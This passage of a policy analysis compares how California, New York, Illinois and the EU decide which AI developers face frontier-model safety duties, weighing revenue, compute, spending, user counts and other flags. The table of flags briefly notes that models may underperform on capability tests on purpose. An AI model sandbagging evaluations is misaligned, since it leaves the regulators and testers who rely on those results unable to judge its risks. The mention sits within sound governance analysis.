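| Compute | More than 10^26 operations, used or intended | More than 10^26 operations, used or intended | More than 10^26 operations; intended compute not mentioned |
| Revenue, for large developers | More than $500 million, gross | More than $500 million, gross | More than $500 million, gross |
| Year measured | Previous calendar year | Previous calendar year | Previous calendar year |
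| Affiliates | Revenue added together | Revenue added together | Revenue added together |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |

SB 53 counts compute that a developer intends to use, but only once training has begun. A company planning a run of 3×10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, not when it buys the chips or approves the budget. The definition takes into account how much compute the developer plans to use, but leaves out what it expects the model to achieve and how many people it hopes will use it.

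New York copied this wording, but Illinois left it out. The Illinois law covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power. A court might well apply that to an unfinished run, since "initiates" would otherwise add very little. But a developer in Illinois could still argue that the law doesn't apply until the run passes 10^26 operations.

All three laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer can't avoid them by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. The laws are less clear about startups that fine-tune another company's open model. They count modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could mean that the startup must count the original run too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*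 (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning changes the model, so startups that do it may not fit that description. Either way, the revenue condition would keep most of them out of the upper tier.

The affiliate rule adds up the revenue of every company under common control, so a research laboratory with no sales counts as large from the start if a big company owns it. The rule explicitly covers direct ownership, which the FRONTIER Act in Congress arguably does not. It also counts revenue of every kind, so an oil company that trained one model of this size for its own geologists would be a large frontier developer.

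A developer's duties depend on its tier. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. In Illinois they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that this is more than California or New York requires. In all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. The penalties reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

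### How New York dropped its compute-cost test

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 closely resembled SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. Developers had to calculate the compute cost using cloud prices, as in SB 1047, but the New York bill counted only the final training run. A "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models.

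The second condition totaled a company's spending on all its frontier models, but it added almost nothing, because any developer with an ordinary frontier model had already spent $100 million on that model alone. The company with five $90 million models would again have fallen outside the law. None of its $450 million counted, because none of the five was a frontier model.

The $100 million total mattered only for distilled models. The bill also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own training compute cost more than $5 million. A startup with one distilled model costing $6 million would have had no duties, because all the duties fell on large developers and it would have needed 17 such models to pass $100 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the old test as requiring over $5 million for one model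 and over $100 million overall, without mentioning that the $5 million threshold applied only to distilled models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) reports that she and legislative leaders agreed to replace the compute-cost thresholds with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. If that date is right, the spending test may technically have been in force for about a week, because the original act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it.

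Hochul's stated reason for the agreed changes was to bring New York's approach closer to California's SB 53, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The technology industry had also pressed for changes. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text emerged after this pressure conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The National Law Review also attributes the $500 million figure to the governor's negotiations, but it wrongly expected the law to keep the $100 million compute condition as well.

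Consistency is a sensible reason for the change, because a developer operating in both states can work out its status once, but it doesn't show that revenue identifies dangerous developers better than spending does. The same amendment also made the law less strict in other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, finds a similar pattern across the country, in that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

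The amended act is broader than the 2025 version in some respects. It applies once training begins, whereas the 2025 version covered only a developer that "has trained" a frontier model, and it adds the affiliate rule. But its definition of "deploy" is narrower. In the 2025 version, deploying a model included using it oneself, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating that model, so a company needed a safety protocol before using a new model in its own business. Under the amended act, a company deploys a model only by making it available to someone else.

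A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, also uses a $100 million test, but to determine which developers could receive liability protection. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in compute. Their developers would be protected from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. A developer would therefore have a reason to overstate its training costs in order to qualify.

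### Why lawmakers might prefer revenue

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including its thresholds. The department must consider how far in advance developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Revenue is easier to measure and verify than training spending. A company knows in January roughly what it sold the year before. To calculate that figure, it doesn't have to choose a price for cloud computing or divide the cost of shared experiments among models. Auditors check the revenue of every listed company, and many private companies have audited accounts for their investors.

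Developers would also find it hard to understate their revenue. A developer with $520 million in sales would have to give up $20 million of them to stay under the threshold. That would be a poor trade if compliance costs $3 million a year, as in the earlier example, though delaying a few invoices until January might achieve the same result at lower cost.

Some disputes would remain, because the statutes don't define "gross revenues". Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps a quarter. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts everything customers paid and $450 million if it counts only what it received. The laws also don't expressly require a developer to file its revenue figure. New York's disclosure statement has to list owners and contacts, but the state office can demand further information.

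A better argument for using revenue is that a developer with $500 million in AI sales certainly has paying customers. The argument from spending was weakest where it inferred wide use from a large budget. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth were both expensive, but few people used either directly.

The statutes count all revenue, not just AI revenue. Alphabet and Meta would pass the threshold on advertising alone, even if nobody used their models. Conversely, millions of people might download a free model without paying its developer anything. Counting AI revenue separately, as Anthropic proposed in 2026, would solve the problem with advertising but would still not account for free downloads.

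The people who wrote these laws seem to have cared most about ability to pay. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers", and the legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York also makes large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them, a provision that MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* identifies as new in the final version. Illinois has a similar charge. If such an office cost $10 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold.

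Appenzeller and Perault made the startups' version of the case on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups. Startups often spend investors' money for years before they sell much, and a revenue threshold exempts them from the heavier duties during those years. Their point that a startup shouldn't answer for what other developers spent is still a good one, but it isn't a reason to exempt a laboratory that has itself raised $2 billion and can afford an auditor.

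An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53's targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", but identifies them by their compute and revenue, neither of which measures expense. For now, using revenue instead of spending changes little about which of the leading companies the laws cover, because those companies both spend heavily and sell a great deal. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026, for example, was about twenty times the revenue threshold. The change matters for developers that have money but few customers.

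### Laboratories with no customers

A developer decides how much to spend before it has a model, and it earns revenue from the model afterward. Revenue can confirm that an earlier product found buyers, but it is very weak evidence of what the developer is trying to build next. One company might earn $600 million from an old chatbot that it is improving only modestly, while another earns nothing because it is putting everything into a much more ambitious system.

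The laws are weakest where a developer uses a powerful model only internally. Only large frontier developers must send the state a summary of risks from internal use, and an independent developer normally becomes large through sales. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it reaches superintelligence, could therefore train a model with 10^27 operations and run it for years without sending a summary. It also wouldn't have to publish a transparency report, because it would not have released the model.

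It would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it also couldn't punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers. The civil penalties wouldn't apply to it, but California lets employees sue over retaliation. New York's act might not apply at all, since it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state.

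California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53's findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further legislation. Leaving that legislation for later is reasonable for models that are inexpensive to train, which a spending threshold would also miss. It is less reasonable for a frontier laboratory that counts as small only because it has no sales.

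### A developer that spends first and sells later

Suppose a new, independent company opens in all three states in January 2027, with a budget of $2 billion for general-purpose AI research that year. On 1 June it begins a training run of 3×10^26 operations, which would cost $200 million at cloud prices. The run finishes at the end of September, and in October the company starts using the model for its own drug research. It begins selling access in March 2028 and earns $200 million that year. In August 2029 its sales for the year pass $500 million, and by December they reach $900 million.

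| Rule | First applies | Event |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion research trigger, counting planned spending | January 2027 | Company adopts its budget |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Just before 1 June 2027 | Company is about to train a $200 million model |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, basic duties | 1 June 2027 | Training begins |
| SB 315, basic duties | 1 June 2027, or about 11 July on a narrow reading | Training begins, or passes 10^26 operations |
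| RAISE Act, 2025 version | October 2027 | Company puts the finished model to use |
| All three final laws, duties of large developers | 1 January 2030 | Revenue for the previous calendar year exceeds $500 million |
| SB 315, yearly audits | 1 April 2030 | 90 days after the company first counts as large |

The company would use its model for 27 months, and sell access to it for 22 of those, before any of the three states required it to publish a safety framework. The requirement would begin more than four months after its sales passed $500 million in August 2029, because the laws apply based on revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers can replace a model several times in 27 months. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 within six months of GPT-4.5.

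The company could have afforded to comply earlier. Paperwork and audits costing $3 million a year would have taken 0.15% of its first-year budget, compared with 0.6% of revenue for a company whose revenue has just reached $500 million.

The dates would change if a firm with $10 billion of revenue controlled the company. The affiliate rule would then make the company a large frontier developer as soon as training began on 1 June 2027. California's and New York's full requirements would apply at once, and Illinois's safety framework and audit requirements would follow in January 2028. The rule would not apply if the firm supplied the same $2 billion without gaining control, so two laboratories with identical budgets and models could face the full requirements two and a half years apart.

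Lawmakers could close most of this gap by letting a developer qualify as large through either revenue or research spending. If they counted the previous year's spending against a $1 billion threshold, the independent company would qualify on 1 January 2028, two years sooner. If they also counted planned spending, it would qualify on the day it started training.

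## The EU AI Act's criteria and other flags to set beside spending

The EU AI Act combines many more flags than a law that counted either revenue or research spending would. It relies on training compute to identify most of the models that need scrutiny, and gives regulators a longer list of criteria for finding the rest. The list includes the cost of training, but only as a way to estimate compute.

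### Two routes to "systemic risk"

The Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact under the criteria in Annex XIII.

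The European Commission's *Article 52* (text as of July 2026) requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. A company that has planned a run of 5×10^25 operations therefore can't wait until training ends to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

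At the prices used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million to $16 million, a small sum for a leading developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26.

The second route covers models below the line. The Commission can open a case itself or respond to a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel set up by the Act, but in either case the Commission decides whether to classify the model. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. This route will usually be slower than the first, because the panel needs some evidence of what a model can do or how many people use it, and most such evidence appears after training.

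The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, though it may protect trade secrets. It does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII so far, and its guidelines do not settle how it would do so. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the guidelines issued up to July 2026. They include one set from July 2025 on the duties of general-purpose model developers, but none devoted to Annex XIII.

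### What Annex XIII counts

Three of the criteria concern what goes into a model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which regulators can also infer from the estimated cost, time or energy of training. The six-operations rule relates parameters, data size and compute, so anyone who knows two of them can calculate the third. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training data took about 10^25 operations to train.

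When the numbers diverge, parameters and data are the less reliable ones. Heim and Koessler point out that a mixture-of-experts design can greatly increase the parameter count without a matching gain in capability, and that developers can prune parameters from a finished model with little loss. Tokens are easy to count, but high quality can make up for a small quantity of data, and there is no agreed measure of quality.

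Energy use is also an imprecise measure of training compute. A run of 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers takes about 8 million H100 chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that is about 11 million kilowatt-hours. With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the same electricity would power roughly twice as many operations.

The next criterion is modality, meaning the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text, images or sound. It affects how many uses a model has but has little bearing on how well it performs. Benchmark results and other capability evaluations are more closely related to what worries regulators. The European Commission has advised that, for models behind AI agents, the level of autonomy or the use of tools can decide whether a model is designated.

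The last two criteria concern reach. One is the number of registered end users, and the other is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission must presume such an impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching that number satisfies this one criterion but does not automatically put the model in the systemic-risk class. Because the wording refers to availability rather than use, a developer might arguably meet the presumption if a cloud company with 50,000 European business customers added the model to its catalogue, even if no customer had used it.

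Annex XIII doesn't assign weights to its criteria. Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "an overall assessment" of them. The Commission can therefore designate a cheaply trained model with alarming test results, but a developer can't calculate beforehand whether the Commission will designate its model.

### Counting the people a model reaches

A large budget is poor evidence of wide use, so a direct count of users would add information that spending doesn't provide. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how to count them. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. They exclude people who only read an article that the chatbot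 wrote, because counting them would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model.

Their measure is the number of registered users who send a model more than N requests in a period T, such as a month. They don't specify N. For services without registration, they would count IP addresses, which is slightly less accurate because one person may use several.

Users are harder to count when they reach a model through a programming interface. If a travel company connected its booking assistant to a model through a single account and served 2 million customers, the developer would see one user. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every company serving more than a set number of users, however small the company, report its count, and that regulators add up the counts. They expect the resulting double counting to have a negligible effect.

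They reject the measures that outsiders could collect without anyone's cooperation. Downloads, search volumes and social media mentions reflect popularity, but they don't show how many people in the EU used a particular model last month. Surveys fail because people know that they use ChatGPT, but often not which model they are using. Heim and Koessler rate user numbers as easy to measure, which is compatible with this view if "easy" means easy for whoever runs the service.

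User numbers also indicate a different kind of danger from the one compute thresholds are meant to catch. Röttger and colleagues worry about biases and errors that do little harm to any one person but add up across millions of conversations. A mediocre model can cause these, and they think this is almost certainly happening already, though they write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". The duties that follow a designation are poorly suited to this danger. In the draft code of practice they examined, the four main risks all came from frontier capabilities. Protecting a model from theft does not reduce political bias, although a developer could cover bias in the risk reports the draft required.

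### California's four kinds of threshold

The academics Newsom enlisted when he vetoed SB 1047 had to consider the same choice of measures. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), they sort thresholds into four kinds and find a precedent outside AI for each.

| Kind of threshold | Possible measure for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US workplace rules partly exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records |
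| Cost-level | Compute used in training | US clean-air rules require permits for plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | EU law puts extra duties on online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

They start from the idea that the measure should match the purpose. A legislature that wants to spare startups can use headcount or revenue. One that fears misuse of a dangerous skill should test for that skill, and one that fears large-scale disruption should look at adoption. Spending is a fairly direct measure for a different purpose, which is to learn early what a developer expects to build.

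Three practical tests then narrow the choice. The first is when the quantity becomes known, since a developer can't follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that they apply. Spending does well on this test because developers budget for a training run before starting it. The second is how well people can measure the quantity. Spending does badly here, with figures for GPT-4's cost ranging from $40 million to $800 million. The third is whether outsiders can verify the result. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and hardly any complied. SB 1047 would have had a similar weakness, because developers would have estimated their own costs.

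They advise against using cost-level thresholds alone. Training compute doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it, and models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms may also require regulators to revise the threshold often. If lawmakers use compute at all, they recommend it as a low-effort first screen. They still prefer compute to dollars, which they consider hard to compare between developers.

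They are also wary of generic measures of company size. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have had few employees relative to their importance, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Three months after their report, California adopted SB 53, which uses a total revenue test but exempts firms that have not begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's yearly spending trigger has no compute condition, but most of the criticism does not apply to it because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI research.

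Finally, Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace a measure as well as update its value. The European Commission can partly do this, since it can amend the criteria in Annex XIII. Heim and Koessler mention that regulators could also keep up with the industry by tying the threshold to the largest training run at any time, for instance at a tenth of its compute.

### Nine flags side by side

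The table compares spending with the other signs a regulator or forecaster might use.

| Flag | Bears mainly on | When known | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training or research | Expectation; loosely on capability | Budget before training, total afterward | Auditors and regulators with access to accounts | Misses cheap followers; depends on which costs count |
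| Chip orders and cluster size | Expectation | Months or years before training | Chip suppliers and cloud companies | The chips may serve customers; developers can split work between suppliers |
| Power contracts | Expectation | Often a year or more before training | Electricity companies and grid operators | Other computing uses power too; small runs don't stand out |
| Hiring | Expectation | Continuously | Anyone, roughly, from public profiles and job advertisements | Automation can reduce the need for researchers |
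| Stated aims | Expectation and intention | At any time | Anyone can read them, but few can judge their sincerity | Companies boast to investors or stay silent |
| Capability tests | Capability; danger, if the tests cover dangerous skills | During and after training | Outside testers with access to the model | Developers or models can underperform on purpose |
| Inference compute | Deployment; sometimes capability | Once the model is running | The developer and its cloud suppliers | Doesn't separate many users from heavy use by a few |
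| Internal use | Deployment inside the company; danger | Once staff use the model | The developer, its auditors and its staff | Outsiders may never hear of it |
| User numbers | Deployment; danger from bias and errors | After release | Companies that offer the model | Leaves out unreleased and stolen models |

Cluster size is useful because it limits what a developer can train in a given time. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast enough networking. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak 16-bit speed. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 33 days. A regulator who knows of the cluster can therefore tell that a run of this size could be over within weeks, though not whether the owner plans one.

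Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari rates this as the most readily available kind of monitoring, but each company sees only its own customers, and billing records don't cover chips that a developer owns. Software can also distinguish AI training from other computing work by patterns in power and network use. In one set of tests, this method was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, though researchers have not systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.

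Electricity use reveals large projects better than small ones. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 H100s would draw 140 megawatts, over 900 times as much, and would be hard to hide from a grid operator. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would draw about 3 megawatts, which could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Ansari adds that power data can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

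Hiring may become a misleading flag. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI systems have taken over AI development. One is the number of researchers, because a company that automates research may need fewer of them. A forecaster could therefore mistake a hiring freeze for a loss of ambition when the company is automating its research.

Another of their metrics is capital's share of research spending. If a laboratory spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff, the share is 60%. If those figures become $1.8 billion and $200 million the next year, the share rises to 90%. The change might mean that AI systems now do much of the research, or just that the laboratory bought far more chips and lost some people to a rival. Chan and colleagues think such metrics are most useful together, and they suggest that governments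 confidentially collect the sensitive ones, such as how developers divide their compute and how they use AI in high-stakes decisions.

Internal use matters because a model can affect the world before anyone outside the company can buy it. Chan and colleagues describe how automating AI research could both weaken and strengthen oversight. Automated researchers could produce more work than people can check, and with fewer staff involved, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities. But AI systems also leave detailed logs and could help check one another. Total research spending doesn't show which effect is larger.

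Inference compute is ambiguous in a similar way, because a regulator who sees only the total can't tell what it is used for. Suppose a model performs 2×10^11 operations for each token it produces. Ten million customers who each receive 5,000 tokens a day would use 10^22 operations a day, and so would 100,000 automated researchers that each produce 500,000 tokens a day inside one laboratory. The first case is a popular product, and the second might be an attempt to automate the laboratory's own science.

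Training thresholds leave out inference compute, so they can miss capable models. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons at greater length. Such a model would fall well below the EU's threshold. Ansari lists 20 ways to govern inference and judges that companies already use the basic technology for 15. But none would be adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the chip-hours of a training run.

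Capability tests are the most direct of the nine flags, but they depend on cooperation. Heim and Koessler note that a company can choose favourable tests, that small changes in a prompt can alter the results, and that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks a skill. They rate eleven possible measures on seven features. None rates high on both correlation with every kind of risk and ease of measurement. Spending isn't one of the eleven measures, but correlation with cost is one of the seven features, because Heim and Koessler want the burden to fall on developers who can afford it.

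### Four invented developers

Four made-up companies show which flags appear together. A new laboratory spends $2 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI and has not yet trained a large model. A follower spends $6 million training a model that comes close to the frontier, then releases it as a free download, and 20 million people use it through various services. A weather company spends $150 million on a forecasting model for a few hundred meteorologists. A secretive developer spends $300 million on a model that is excellent at hacking and uses it only for its own research.

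| Flag | New laboratory | Follower | Weather company | Secretive developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chips and cluster | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring | Yes | No | No | No |
| Aims at general-purpose AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability tests | Nothing to test yet | Yes | No | Yes, if testers get access |
| Inference compute | No | Scattered among many hosts | No | Yes |
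| Internal use | No | No | No | Yes |
| User numbers | No | Yes | No | No |

Every flag on the new laboratory is evidence of what the laboratory expects. Together, the flags justify asking about its plans and security, but they don't justify restricting a model that may turn out badly. The EU Act would require a laboratory that intends to release its model in Europe to notify the Commission once it knew the model would pass 10^25 operations.

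The follower's only flag before its model exists is its talk of general-purpose AI, which is weak evidence because any developer can say the same. By the time test results and user counts are available, people have already downloaded copies. The Commission could designate the model based on both, perhaps after an alert from the scientific panel, but it could not recall those copies.

Spending, chips and power use all flag the weather company, and a capability test then clears it. The EU's systemic-risk rules would not cover it in the first place, because they apply only to general-purpose models.

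Spending is most useful as evidence when a developer keeps its model secret. The model would have no public users, benchmark results or revenue, but the developer would still have a training budget. The law is less clear about unreleased systems. Ansari cites a study by Pistillo which finds that the EU AI Act covers AI systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but notes that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply while such systems are running.

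### One flag or several

If any one flag were enough, regulators would look at all four companies, including the weather company. If they required both spending and a worrying test result, they would look at only the secretive developer, and only if testers gained access. If they required both spending and many users, they would look at none of the four.

Heim and Koessler recommend pairing compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. The first pairing is the filter described earlier, in which compute determines which models to test. It easily removes the weather company but misses the follower, because no one tests a model below the compute threshold. The second pairing makes more sense if meeting either threshold is enough. If the user count applied only to models above the compute threshold, it couldn't catch any widely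 used model that compute had missed.

The earlier example of 1,000 projects, ten of them important, shows the drawback of each choice. The spending flag identified nine of the ten and wrongly picked 20 others. Suppose a second flag identifies seven of the ten and wrongly picks 30 others, and that the two flags' errors are independent.

| Rule | Important projects caught | False positives | Share of flagged projects that matter |
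|---|---|---|---|
| Spending flag only | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Second flag only | 7 | 30 | 19% |
| Either flag | 9.7 | 49.4 | 16% |
| Both flags | 6.3 | 0.6 | 91% |

Accepting either flag nearly eliminates misses but more than doubles the false positives, so it suits only light duties such as registration. Requiring both nearly eliminates false positives but misses almost four in ten important projects, so it suits a burdensome duty better than initial screening. Adding more alternative flags also adds false positives. If nine independent flags each wrongly flagged about 2% of the unimportant projects, a rule that accepted any one of them would pick out about 165 of those projects.

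These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the flags are independent. Spending, chip orders and power contracts often come from one decision to build a large cluster. If the second flag were a power contract, requiring both might still catch nine important projects and still pick about 20 others, so the regulator would have gained almost nothing. The three are useful for checking one another, since a developer that reports a $20 million budget but draws 140 megawatts should be asked to explain the mismatch. A second flag meant to identify important projects should come from a different part of the table, such as a test result or a count of users.

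A rule can also combine the two approaches. A regulator could look at any developer that either spends heavily on AI meant to be general-purpose or has a model with worrying test results. This would select the new laboratory, the secretive developer and the follower, which spending alone would miss. It would leave out the weather company, whose AI isn't meant to be general-purpose. But the regulator would find the follower only after someone had tested its model, so a government using this rule would have to pay for routine tests of cheap models as well as expensive ones.
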